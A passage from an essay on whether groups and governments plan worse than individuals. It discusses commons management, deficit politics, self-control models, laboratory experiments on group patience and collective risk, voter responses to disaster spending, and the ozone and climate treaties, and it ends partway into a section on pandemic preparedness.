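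Ostrom found that the arrangements that lasted tended to share several features. It was clear who belonged, the people affected could help change the rules, the monitors answered to the users, and penalties began small and rose for repeat offenders. A penalty would also work in the five-state game, since any fine above 6 for not paying would make paying the better choice.

However, somebody has to impose the fine, and each state would again rather leave that work to the others. Alanya's fishers avoid this problem because monitoring is in their own interest. A fisher who arrives at a good spot on his day and finds another boat there has every reason to complain.

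Ostrom's cases show that such groups can succeed without anyone ruling them, but they are less encouraging about the whole world. The fishers can see one another's boats, and they know within a season whether the system works. States that cut their emissions or give up a weapon may have to rely on one another's reports, and the people who benefit most may not be born yet, so they can't object. In a 1999 article in *Science*, Ostrom and her colleagues admitted that global problems are harder, partly because we have only one globe to experiment with.

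### Spending it before the other party does

A single government can make short-sighted choices even without free riders, because it may lose the next election. In *Voting on the Budget Deficit*, Tabellini and Alesina (1988) built a model in which nobody is impatient and everybody has the same time horizon, but the majority often votes to borrow too much.

In a simple version, one party cares only about defence and the other only about schools. The country has a budget of 100 in each of two years. It can borrow without interest in the first year and must repay everything in the second. The benefit of spending is the square root of the amount spent, so each extra unit adds less benefit than the one before. The defence party is in power now and has an even chance of losing the next election. If it loses, the schools party will spend all the available money on schools.

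If the defence party balances the budget, it can expect a benefit of

√100 + ½√100 = 15

If it borrows 60, it spends 160 now and leaves 40 for next year:

√160 + ½√40 ≈ 15.8

The governing party can't do better by borrowing a different amount, because half the time the repayment will come out of schools, which it doesn't care about. If it were certain of staying in power, it would borrow nothing, and with a 90 per cent chance of staying, it would borrow about 10.

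The schools party would do the same in its place. Before either knows who will win the first election, both would therefore prefer a rule against borrowing. For each party, the deficit is as bad as cutting the budget from 100 to 90 in both years.

The result is less clear if the parties disagree only mildly. A government may then want to save a little, as insurance against a successor whose choices it would like less. But Tabellini and Alesina show that it will still borrow under a wide range of assumptions about how the benefit of extra spending declines as spending rises. In Alesina and Tabellini's *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt* (1990), two governments with different tastes alternate in office. Debt is larger the more they disagree and the less likely the current government is to win re-election.

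Uncertainty about who will govern next can also lead voters to put too much into long-lasting projects, according to work by Amihai Glazer that Tabellini and Alesina mention. A majority that builds a dam makes a choice that its successors can't easily undo. So the prospect of turnover encourages a government both to spend money that its opponents would otherwise spend and to build things they will be stuck with. Both incentives lead it to neglect dull, reversible work like maintenance.

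In American polls of the 1980s, a large majority of voters favoured a constitutional amendment to balance the budget, but far fewer supported any particular measure to reduce the deficit. Tabellini and Alesina suggest that these voters needn't have been confused, because each majority would like to bind later majorities without being bound itself. If the rule takes effect in the future and a simple majority can repeal it, the majority at that time will do so.

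The country could require a larger majority for repeal, but then it might be unable to borrow in a war or a deep recession, and nobody can list every emergency in advance. *The Political Economy of Government Debt* (Alesina and Passalacqua, 2015) reviews the explanations of excessive borrowing and the numerical rules and institutional designs that might restrain it.

Tabellini and Alesina point out an odd asymmetry in their model. A government can't bind its successors' spending, but it can apparently bind them to repay its debts. They suggest that governments rarely default on their own citizens because the citizens who hold the bonds would fight a default. If so, successors are more likely to keep a promise when breaking it would hurt people with influence.

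### The smoker as a committee

Tabellini and Alesina compare their voters to a consumer described by Strotz (1955) in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, who makes a plan and later wants to abandon it, although nothing unexpected has happened. Later economists treated such a person as a series of selves, each in charge for a while, much like a series of governments.

This reverses the usual comparison in the debate about civilisation. Bach and Ord treat the individual as the model planner and find that humanity falls short. But if a person is herself a succession of decision-makers who want different things, the individual is a less impressive standard, and the methods people use to manage themselves may be methods for managing a group.

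Strotz described two ways a person can deal with later selves who may not follow her plan. She can *precommit*, which means removing her later self's chance to do otherwise. If she can't do that, she can choose the best plan that her later selves will be willing to carry out. A smoker who knows that he won't stop completely in January might plan to stop smoking indoors, and manage it.

Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, complained that Strotz and others had written about inconsistency and precommitment without addressing self-control directly. They treated a person like an organisation in which a far-sighted planner tries to restrain a series of short-sighted doers, much as a firm's owner tries to restrain its staff.

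The economist Thomas Schelling collected examples of how people outwit themselves, such as putting the alarm clock on the other side of the room. He also described a clinic in Denver where cocaine addicts could write a letter confessing their addiction and leave it with the staff, who would post it if the patient later failed a drug test. A doctor might address his letter to the board that could take away his licence. The patient writes the letter because he wants to quit, and the threat of exposure gives him a reason not to use the drug when he craves it a month later.

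The psychiatrist George Ainslie was more interested in how people manage without such devices. He thought that the selves bargain, and that a personal rule works because each choice sets a precedent for later ones. To use the figures for the wood, suppose that one person discounts the future the way Nora and Tom do together, and that every year, for ever, she can have 10 units at once or 13 units a year later. If she considers only this year's choice, she prefers the 10, because the 13 is worth 9.1 to her now. If she decides for all the years together, always taking the 10 is worth 60 and always waiting is worth 65, so she adopts a rule of waiting.

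Each year, however, she does best if she makes one exception and keeps to the rule afterwards, which is worth 65.9. She will keep to the rule only as long as she believes that an exception today would end it. This is why smokers who are trying to stop argue with themselves about whether a cigarette at a wedding counts as breaking the rule.

### What a government can learn from a smoker

The idea of personal rules also applies fairly well to groups. A committee that votes on each year's spending separately will keep deciding that the current year is an exception. If it votes on one policy for all years, the same members with the same preferences may choose to wait, as the comparison of 65 with 60 shows. The policy then depends on precedent in much the same way as the smoker's rule does. A finance minister who declares an emergency is arguing for an exception, as the smoker does about the wedding.

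A government can also use Strotz's second strategy. If it expects its opponents to win, it can prefer plans they would be willing to continue, even if another plan would be better if its allies carried it out. It can also spread the benefits so that enough people would defend the plan later, as bondholders defend the repayment of a debt.

Precommitment is harder to transfer. A person who wants to bind her later selves needs nobody's agreement, because on the evening when she sets the alarm she is the only one in charge. A group has to agree on what to commit to. Roessler, Shelegia and Strulovici (2015), in *Collective Commitment*, explain why a majority may be unable to, using the example of the underground railway in Rome. Digging a new line may turn up ancient ruins, and the city would then have to choose between finishing the line and preserving the ruins. Suppose that the chance of finding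 any is one half, and that three equal groups of voters expect these benefits:

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't dig | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dig, and finish the line whatever turns up | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Dig, but stop if there are ruins | −0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

If workers find ruins, groups B and C will vote to preserve them. Group A wants a railway and foresees this, so it votes against digging. C also votes against digging, because there may be no ruins. The city therefore does nothing, although the three groups together would gain from either of the other policies.

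Every binding promise the city could make about the line loses to some other proposal. A and B would vote for a promise to finish the line over doing nothing. But B and C would rather promise to stop for ruins, and A and C would rather do nothing than make that promise. Roessler and colleagues prove that if voters decide everything by simple majority, either no commitment would beat what they would do anyway, or the commitments form a cycle like this one.

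The result extends to other voting rules, as long as the people who could win the later vote also decide whether to bind it in advance. Commitment can help when a different set of people makes the promise. A smoker who locks away his cigarettes in the evening restricts his morning self, who would never agree to it. Similarly, the founders of a state can write a constitution that later majorities can't easily change. The smoker may be annoyed the next day, but he also gets the healthier lungs. A generation that locks in a policy imposes it on other people, who had no vote and may know better.

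Willpower is the part of the comparison that carries over least well from individuals to groups. More patience may be all a smoker needs, since he both pays for the cigarettes and benefits from stopping. In the five-state game, even perfectly patient states refuse to pay unless there are inspectors, penalties or a reason to fear one another's reaction. That fear can't work between generations. If one state cheats, the others can stop paying the next year, but people born in 2100 can't withhold anything from people who died in 2080.

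Precommitment also needs an enforcer who won't give in. The patient in Denver relied on the clinic to post his letter even if he begged the staff not to. A government can rely on its courts to some extent, and a small state can make its commitments more credible by signing a treaty with its neighbours. But when all the world's states make a commitment together, there is no outside body to enforce it, so each state has to rely on the others to do so.

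## Do groups plan worse than individuals in experiments?

Nora, Tom and the five states are invented examples, which leave out how real people can argue and give way to one another when they decide together. Economists and psychologists have tested in laboratories whether people become more short-sighted when they choose in small groups. They mostly don't seem to when the group has only its own money and future to consider.

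### A hundred euros tomorrow or next month

Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and l'Haridon (2013), in *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions*, made the most direct comparison. They recruited 60 people from the University of Rennes for three sessions, four weeks apart. Each person chose between €100 at a later date and a smaller sum four or eight weeks earlier. The researchers looked for the earlier sum that the person valued as much as the later €100, and counted the decision as patient if the person would accept no less than €100 at the earlier date.

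The same people also decided in twelve fixed groups of five. A group had €500 to share equally, so each member had as much at stake as when she chose alone. Over four rounds, each member anonymously proposed a sum and then saw the other four proposals. Then they voted, and the median of the five votes became the group's decision. In every session each participant had a one-in-five chance of receiving the money from one of her choices.

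Individuals were patient in 42 per cent of their decisions and groups in 81 per cent. Ten of the twelve groups (83 per cent) were patient most of the time, compared with 30 per cent of individuals.

The groups were also more consistent. The researchers asked about the same pair of dates again four weeks later to see whether anyone had reversed a plan. The groups' answers hardly changed, and individuals' answers changed by only two or three per cent on average. The one clear change was that individuals became slightly more patient as the date approached, which is the opposite of what happens with a smoker. Groups therefore differed from individuals much more in patience than in consistency.

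This doesn't contradict Jackson and Yariv's theorem about dictatorial rankings, which doesn't apply to single payments like those in Rennes. The groups also behaved somewhat as though their patient members were dictators. For nearly four in five patient people, the group's choice matched their own in more than four of the six decisions, but this was true of no impatient person. The group's choice was more patient than the member's own in 54 per cent of cases and less patient in 8 per cent.

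So the impatient members gave way. Denant-Boemont and colleagues calculated what a planner would have chosen by combining the members' private answers, and found those choices inconsistent, so exchanging proposals must have helped make the groups consistent. Perhaps the patient members persuaded the others, although they could send only numbers, not arguments. But €500 was also the top of the scale, which made it an easy number to agree on. Groups settled on it 36 per cent of the time when exactly two members proposed it in the first round, and 74 per cent of the time when more than two did. If a different number had been the obvious one to agree on, the groups might have planned less well.

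People who sign up for three sessions over eight weeks are also probably better than most at keeping to a schedule, and the French Treasury guaranteed the later payments, which made waiting safer than it usually is. These features apply to individuals and groups alike, so they cast less doubt on the comparison between the two than on how patient and consistent participants were overall. The journal version, *Patience and time consistency in collective decisions* (2016), reports further evidence that the effect comes from deciding as a group, not from practice or from choosing on other people's behalf.

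A more serious worry is that choices about money may be a poor test of planning. In *Working over Time* (2015), Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger asked people to schedule both work and payments. Participants were almost consistent over time about money but considerably more inclined to put off work when the time came. Most plans require somebody to do something unpleasant on a particular day, whereas the groups in Rennes only had to wait for a bank transfer.

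### One person choosing for three

A well-known experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) asked 60 participants at the University of California, Los Angeles, to act as planners for others who differed in patience. Each participant made 38 choices alone, and each choice set the payments for three members of a group. At the end of a round, the planner's choice determined what another participant earned in one of those three roles. Participants earned $39 on average, plus a $5 fee.

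The researchers created patience and impatience by calculating what delayed rewards were worth to members, so nobody had to wait for anything. Suppose the choice is between 105 units now and 160 one period later, and the discount factor is 0.2 for member 1 and 0.9 for member 2. The 160 units are then worth 32 to member 1 and 144 to member 2. If both options move one period further away, both become worth less to these two members. Member 3 gets 80 whatever happens.

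| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 units now | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 units one period later | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 units one period later | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 units two periods later | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

A planner who wants the largest total takes the 105 when it is available now, but plans to wait when both options are in the future. More than a third of the participants chose this way. Across all such choices, three-quarters of the planners favoured the present, and only one of the 60 was consistent. Roughly a third chose as if they cared only about the total, while the others also disliked inequality between the members.

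This confirms that people who try to be fair to patient and impatient members will look short-sighted, as the mathematics predicts. It is weaker evidence about groups, because no group made the decisions. The planners mostly saw only the final payments, without dates, so they were dividing money between strangers. The bias towards the present appears only when we translate their choices back into time. Jackson and Yariv left out the dates to rule out the possibility that the planners were impatient themselves. But the planners could not ask the impatient member to wait, whereas the groups in Rennes had four rounds in which an impatient member could change her mind.

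### Less myopic, and worse neighbours

*Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?* (Kugler, Kausel and Kocher, 2012) reviews 25 years of research on how groups behave in games and concludes that groups come closer than individuals to the rational, selfish player of economics textbooks. Conversable Economist's *Are Groups More Rational than Individuals* (2012) discusses a review by Gary Charness and Matthias Sutter that reached much the same view, and adds that this behaviour doesn't always benefit the groups' members.

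The most relevant study in Kugler and colleagues' review concerns a resource that people can use up, like a fishery. Gillet, Schram and Sonnemans found that groups were less short-sighted than individuals when they had the resource to themselves, but competed harder for it than individuals did when several users shared it.

Other experiments suggest why. In the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game similar to the five-state game, groups betray each other more often than individuals do in nearly every study. One explanation is that members encourage one another to be selfish on the group's behalf. Another is that they expect the other group to be greedy and want to protect themselves, and a third is that nobody can tell which member proposed the betrayal. In one experiment, a single member who wanted to betray the other side persuaded the whole group more than half the time. Talking to the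 other side also helps groups less than it helps individuals, because groups trust each other's promises less.

There are exceptions. Teams did better than individuals in a set of games where everyone gains by settling on the same choice, and groups and individuals behaved alike in a game about taxing another player's money.

The evidence on the separate parts of planning is also mixed. In one study, discussion cut people's overconfidence by about a quarter, which should improve their foresight. But groups tend to talk about what most members already know, and information that only one or two people hold may never come up. Groups can also stick with a plan for too long. When the psychologist Glen Whyte presented people with a failing project on which a lot of money had already been spent, groups were more likely than individuals to keep funding it.

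So laboratory experiments give little support to the simple claim that people become short-sighted when they decide together. If there is a problem, it arises between groups, or between people who share a danger and have nobody to decide for them.

### Six players and a target of €120

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) designed a game of this second kind. Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, the players keep whatever they haven't paid in, and the fund pays for a newspaper advertisement about the climate. If it falls short, they lose all their remaining money with a probability they know from the start. Ten groups played the game at each of three levels of risk.

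| Chance of losing everything | Each player's result if all pay €20 | Average result if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Only the first row is evidence of human folly, though people sometimes cite all three. At a risk of 10 per cent, a group that pays gives up €20 per person to avoid an average loss of €4, and at 50 per cent paying makes no difference on average. The groups that failed at those two risk levels may have planned well.

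When the risk was 90 per cent, half of the groups failed, although success would have left everyone five times better off. A single person with the same choice would only have to compare €20 with €4. The groups that failed fell just short of the target, so their players had contributed nearly enough to be safe and then mostly lost the rest of their money anyway.

Their problem differed slightly from that of the five states, for whom refusing to pay is best whatever the others do. In the experiment, if the other five players pay €100 between them, the sixth does best by paying the last €20. Each player would still like someone else to pay more than a fair share, so they hold back in the early rounds and hope to make up the difference later. But six players can add at most €24 in the last round, so a group that is €26 short by then will fail even if every member wants to pay.

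The economist Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on the experiment, told the news agency IPS that failed groups might learn to do better if they played again. They probably would, since players who lost their money because their group fell a few euros short of the target would surely pay earlier the next time. A civilisation can't learn this way from a danger it meets only once, though it could perhaps learn from smaller dangers of the same kind.

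### Nobody knows where the edge is

Everyone in this game knows that the target is €120. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg varied what the players knew. When players knew exactly how much the group had to contribute to avoid the disaster, they almost always avoided it. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when players didn't know how much the group had to contribute.

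The figures of the six-player game can show why. Suppose that the target is equally likely to be anywhere between €100 and €140, and that each player has about €20 left. Once the fund is in that range, another €2 has a 5 per cent chance of being what saves the group, and a saved player avoids a 90 per cent chance of losing €20:

0.05 × 0.9 × €20 = €0.90

The payment costs the player €2 and brings her 90 cents, while the six players together gain €5.40. No player can decide the outcome with her €2 any more, and the players are again in the same position as the five states.

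Foresight therefore matters more here than in the five-state game, where better forecasts changed nothing. Learning that the outcome will be very bad rather than bad adds little, but learning precisely where the danger begins can change what each party should sensibly do. Unfortunately, the location of a threshold is often what scientists are least able to provide.

Real parties also differ in wealth. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) repeats Milinski's game at a risk of 90 per cent and compares it with a version in which players start with between €20 and €60. The poorer players gave a larger share of their money than the richer ones, sometimes twice as large. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (2023) reports a similar pattern. It also reports that the amounts players thought were fair didn't add up to the target, so their groups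 would have missed it if everyone had paid only that much.

*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) found that groups did better when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected to happen. The messages kept cooperative players from giving up when the fund fell behind, but had no effect on the real free riders.

*Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski, 2015) describes a version of the game that is more like diplomacy, with 18 players in six "countries" of three. In the full article, published in 2016, some countries elected a representative to play for them, and could re-elect or replace them after each game. They tended to elect selfish players, who held out stubbornly while fairer representatives paid more and made up most of the shortfall. Electing a hard bargainer benefited a country as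 long as the other countries had chosen fairer representatives.

### The oak trees

In all of these games, the players themselves benefit, and soon. The environmental scientist Jennifer Jacquet, with Milinski and others, changed this in "Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game" (2013). Groups of six again tried to collect €120, and players took home whatever they had kept. If the group reached the target, each player also secured an extra €45. If it missed, there was a 90 per cent chance that the players would lose this money.

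Seven of ten groups reached the target when players received the extra money the next day, and four of eleven did when players received it seven weeks later. None of the remaining eleven groups reached the target when the researchers instead spent the money on planting oak trees, which would take up carbon dioxide for decades and so benefit people in the future.

With so few groups, the difference between seven of ten and four of eleven could easily be luck. The result for the trees is much clearer, but there the benefit both came later and went to other people. A player who would wait forty years for her own pension might still refuse to buy trees for strangers. The result also doesn't show that groups are worse than individuals here, because many people on their own would prefer the cash too. It is better evidence of how little people will give to the future in such a game than of how badly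 they plan.

### Why three votes out of five saved the pool

The economist Oliver Hauser and three colleagues got a more hopeful result in "Cooperating with the future" (2014). Five players share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills and passes to five new players, who represent the next generation. If they take more, the pool stays empty and all later players get nothing. Players gain nothing by leaving enough behind, because they never play again.

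When each player decided separately, the pool soon ran out. Most players held back and took 10 or less, but a minority took more, and one player taking 20 was enough to ruin the pool even if the other four took 10 each. When the players instead voted on how much to take, and the median vote applied to everyone, the pools consistently survived.

A rough calculation shows how much difference the vote can make without any change in people's characters. Suppose that four people in five are willing to take only 10, and the rest want 20. If they decide separately, the pool survives only when all five are restrained:

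0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

If the median vote binds everyone, the pool survives as long as at least three of the five are restrained, which happens about 94 per cent of the time. The pool has roughly a 55 per cent chance of lasting ten generations with voting, and about a one in 70,000 chance without it.

Hauser and colleagues found a second reason why voting works. Some people will hold back only if they expect others to. When everyone decides separately, such a person may think that the pool will run out anyway and that she might as well take her 20. Under a binding vote, she knows that nobody will exploit her restraint. Voting also works better here because the players choose a single number, which prevents the circular majorities that can arise in votes on more complicated plans.

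Voting failed when it bound only some of the players. In one version, three players had to obey the vote and two could take what they liked, and the pools collapsed again. On the same assumptions as before, such a pool has about a 57 per cent chance of surviving one generation and less than a 0.5 per cent chance of lasting ten. The three bound players also lose the reassurance that voting gave, since they can see that the other two are not bound.

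The method would also fail if most people wanted to use up the resource. A median vote gives the majority what it wants, almost always so in a large population, so in a vote of millions a fall in the restrained share from 51 to 49 per cent would be enough to destroy the pool. Future people have the most to lose and cannot vote. Jacquet's players never reached their target because they cared too little about the future, so the restrained majority in Hauser's game may depend on the setting. His players gave up small sums, needed only three like-minded people, and could picture the next five players fairly easily.

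### Letting software play

Several researchers have put artificial players into these games. In "Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma" (2022), Elias Fernández Domingos and colleagues let people choose a simple program to play the whole game for them. Groups that delegated succeeded more often than groups that played for themselves, probably because people who had chosen a program couldn't take offence halfway through and stop contributing. Groups that mixed people with programs gained less, and participants wrongly expected the programs to contribute little.

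In "Cooperate or Collapse" (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues gave groups of five language models a shared resource, such as a lake full of fish, and let them talk between rounds. Most of the models used up the resource, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. The models did considerably better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everybody did the same. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the scores are a poor guide to how a group of models would behave now. But the effect of the prompt suggests that the models failed partly because they did not think through the consequences of their actions far enough.

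### From eight weeks to forty years

Experiments with five students and a few hundred euros are very different from treaty negotiations, but they can still refute a general claim. If collectives were short-sighted by nature, the groups in Rennes should have done worse than their members, but they did better. Experiments can also separate causes that always occur together in politics. Historians cannot rerun a climate summit with a known threshold, or with a vote that binds everybody, to see what changes.

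The experiments are much less informative about how far ahead people look. The patient groups in Rennes seemed unwilling to accept any less money to get it a month sooner, but the measurement could only show that they discounted the future by less than about 1.2 per cent a month. That rate makes little difference over four weeks, but over forty years it reduces the value of €100 to about 30 cents. A group could therefore count as perfectly patient in the experiment and hardly care about the middle of the century.

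The same five people also came back each time, so they made the plan, kept to it and received the money, whereas a government that makes a forty-year plan will hand it on to perhaps ten later governments. Because the members of a group in Rennes shared the money equally, they could disagree about when to receive it but not about who should get it.

Larger sums could change the results in either direction. A state that could lose a coastline has more reason to pay than a student who could lose €20, but it also has to pay much more, and the government's opponents at home will notice the expense. The experiments on rival groups are a reason for caution, because a delegation at a summit is a group facing other groups, and facing another group made people more suspicious in the laboratory.

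Perhaps the most artificial feature of these experiments is the experimenter, an outsider with no equivalent among the world's states. In Hauser's game, a computer applied the median vote to all five players, and nobody could leave the group when the vote went against them. The players in Rennes knew that the Treasury would pay.

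## How far ahead do real governments and societies plan?

Governments have no experimenter to enforce their plans, but voters in democracies could in principle reward politicians for preparing early and punish them for acting too late.

### Cheques and levees

American voters don't seem to do this with natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) matched the results of five presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004, in almost all of the country's 3,141 counties with records of disaster damage and of federal spending in the three years before each election. It distinguished relief spending after a disaster, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness spending beforehand, such as flood barriers or training for firefighters.

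Counties differ in many ways besides how much the federal government spends on them, so Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself at other elections. They removed the national swing for or against the president's party, then checked whether the party did better where spending had risen more.

Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a US county gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there, and each extra vote cost roughly $27,000. Spending on disaster preparedness had no detectable effect on votes. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

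That would make sense if preparedness didn't work, but it seems to have worked very well. An extra 1 per cent of preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 per cent. Damage averaged $47.0 billion a cycle and preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so the damage prevented per dollar was

(0.105% × $47.0 billion) ÷ (1% × $670 million) ≈ $7.37

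Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar prevents about $15 of damage in total, after including later cycles and allowing for interest and for defences wearing out. This is an average, and the next project would probably achieve less, since governments tend to do the most urgent work first. The margin of error is also wide. At the bottom of the 95 per cent confidence interval, a dollar prevents only about $1.60 of damage in the first cycle, though that would still be a good investment.

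Healy and Malhotra call the voters myopic, but their tests suggest something other than ordinary impatience. Relief in the election year won no more votes than relief spread over three years. Voters also ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within one president's term, so they weren't just crediting the wrong president. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, and clearing debris for a whole town won none. Voters may simply reward cheques, but only 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending went to individuals, so the data can't show whether they would have rewarded, say, a grant to raise their own house above the flood level.

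A large enough disaster can make prevention popular for a while. Experts had been warning about California's levees before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. After the flood, 64 per cent of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By the middle of 2008, only 2 per cent of voters there named flood protection as their top concern. The two polls asked slightly different questions, but the drop is too large for that to explain much of it.

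### Impatient, or just suspicious?

A voter may also reject a good long-term policy because she doubts she will ever see the benefit. In *Does Timing Matter?*, Jacobs and Matthews (2008) tried to separate this doubt from impatience.

Researchers gave 1,067 Americans a short briefing on Social Security, the national pension scheme. It said that the scheme would run short of money, after which taxes would rise and pensions would fall, and that a smaller tax rise and pension cut now would prevent this. The researchers randomly assigned each respondent a version in which the shortage would come in 5, 10 or 40 years. All versions gave the benefits of reform equal prominence, so that distant benefits would be no easier to overlook than near ones.

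Support was about 10 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 100, when the shortage was 5 years away than when it was 40 years away. Jacobs and Matthews then divided respondents by whether they thought the government wasted a lot of tax money. Among those who did, and who had heard nothing about the reform's chances of success, willingness to pay was about 18 points lower in the 40-year version than in the 5-year version. Among the rest, timing made no detectable difference. If people were simply impatient, the longer wait should have reduced willingness to pay among the more trusting respondents too.

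This is suggestive, but Jacobs and Matthews couldn't assign trust at random, and trusting people may differ from suspicious ones in other ways. Two other questions about trust in government showed no such pattern. The researchers also told some respondents that experts agreed the plan would work. This reassurance made no difference to the effect of timing in the 2008 analysis, but their later summary, *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (2013), reports that it shrank the effect significantly. The published article, *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), also attributes most of the discounting to uncertainty. In a similar experiment, however, Finnish citizens only slightly preferred quicker rewards, and trust didn't change that preference.

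Impatient voters and suspicious voters present different problems, which need different remedies. If voters are impatient, a government that wants to act early has to hide the costs or act against voters' wishes. If they are suspicious, they may already want to act but need a reason to believe that the next government won't spend the money on something else. Their suspicion is often reasonable, since a governing party can gain by spending money its rivals had set aside. The expectation that a later government won't follow through can therefore prevent a plan from being adopted. In later studies, Jacobs and Matthews found that Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes for education or the environment if a legally dedicated fund held the money.

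Older evidence that the public is impatient may also partly reflect distrust. According to *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys*, the standard survey questions tend to mix up people's attitudes to delay and risk.

Voters can't be the whole explanation, though, because democracies vary substantially in how willing they are to invest in the long term (Jacobs 2016, *Policy making for the long term in advanced democracies*). The same government can also do well on one problem and badly on another.

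| | Foresight | Decision | Follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | Good | Treaty in 1987, tightened later | Good, despite some illegal production |
| Climate | Good | Pledges too small | Partial, with reversals |
| Pandemics | Good in outline | Partial, with a treaty unfinished | Poor before 2020 |
| Finland's nuclear waste | Good | Timetable set in 1983 | Good, but several years late |

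### The treaty that paid for itself

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. Nobody had yet observed any ozone loss. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

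Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone hole. They first agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. At later meetings they agreed to a nearly complete ban, from 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones, which received money to help them comply. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

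Governments kept enforcing the Montreal Protocol even when someone broke it. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. The treaty's scientific panel said in 2022 that the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica, nearly eighty years after the treaty was signed.

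But the sacrifice was small compared with the benefits. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports in "Of Montreal and Kyoto" (2007) American government estimates that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion, or some 65 times the cost, whereas a state that put in 10 in the five-state game got back only 4. The treaty also restricted trade with countries outside it, which gave them a reason to join. The ozone treaty is good evidence that governments can act on a forecast, but much weaker evidence that they will make large sacrifices for one another.

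### More ambitious about 2050 than about 2030

Scientists forecast global warming well decades ago, so climate policy has not failed for lack of foresight. In 1979 a panel of American scientists estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, which is close to current estimates. In "Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections" (2020), Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 old forecasts with the warming that followed. Fourteen were consistent with it, once the researchers had corrected for emissions and other influences that the modellers couldn't have known in advance.

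The Paris Agreement of 2015 aimed to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C, but let each country choose its own contribution. The UN Environment Programme compares these contributions with the goal each year. According to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), its latest Emissions Gap Report says that warming will now unavoidably exceed 1.5°C by more than 0.1°C. To keep the excess as small as possible, emissions would have to fall from their 2025 level by 18 per cent by 2030 and 45 per cent by 2035. Countries have pledged cuts that add up to 5 to 8 per cent by 2030 and 11 to 15 per cent by 2035.

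By the report's projections for 2100, weak pledges are a bigger problem than failure to keep them. Present policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming. If countries kept their pledges and continued with similar efforts, warming would be 2.6°C, still well above the goal.

If governments also kept their promises to reach net-zero emissions, many of which are due in 2050 or later, they would limit warming to about 2.1°C. Governments have therefore promised most of the improvement for years when somebody else will be in office. Strotz's consumer made a similar plan, to save later, and then changed his mind. The path back to 1.5°C also requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, or about eight years of present emissions.

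Changes of government have visibly damaged climate planning. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century* reports that the American withdrawal and an upward revision of past emissions worsened the outlook from a year earlier, when Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025) gave 2.3 to 2.5°C for the same kind of pledges. The withdrawal also made the world's follow-through look better, because the gap between pledges and policies narrowed largely as a result of the UN no longer counting the American pledge.

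The policies have still helped lower projected warming. Forecasters expected 3 to 3.5°C of warming at the time of the Paris Agreement, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. Part of the improvement comes from cheap wind and solar power, which governments subsidised when it was expensive. But total emissions in 2025, at 58.4 billion tonnes, were almost the same as the year before, and the estimate is too uncertain to show whether they have peaked. In National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030*, Inger Andersen, who heads the UN programme, said "We procrastinated" about the lost chance of staying near 1.5°C.

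### Masks nobody replaced

Governments had long expected something like Covid-19, though Fridman had a point when he told Bach that its danger was unclear at first. Britain's official list of national risks put a flu pandemic at or near the top for years, and in September 2019 an international panel of experts warned of a fast-moving respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people.

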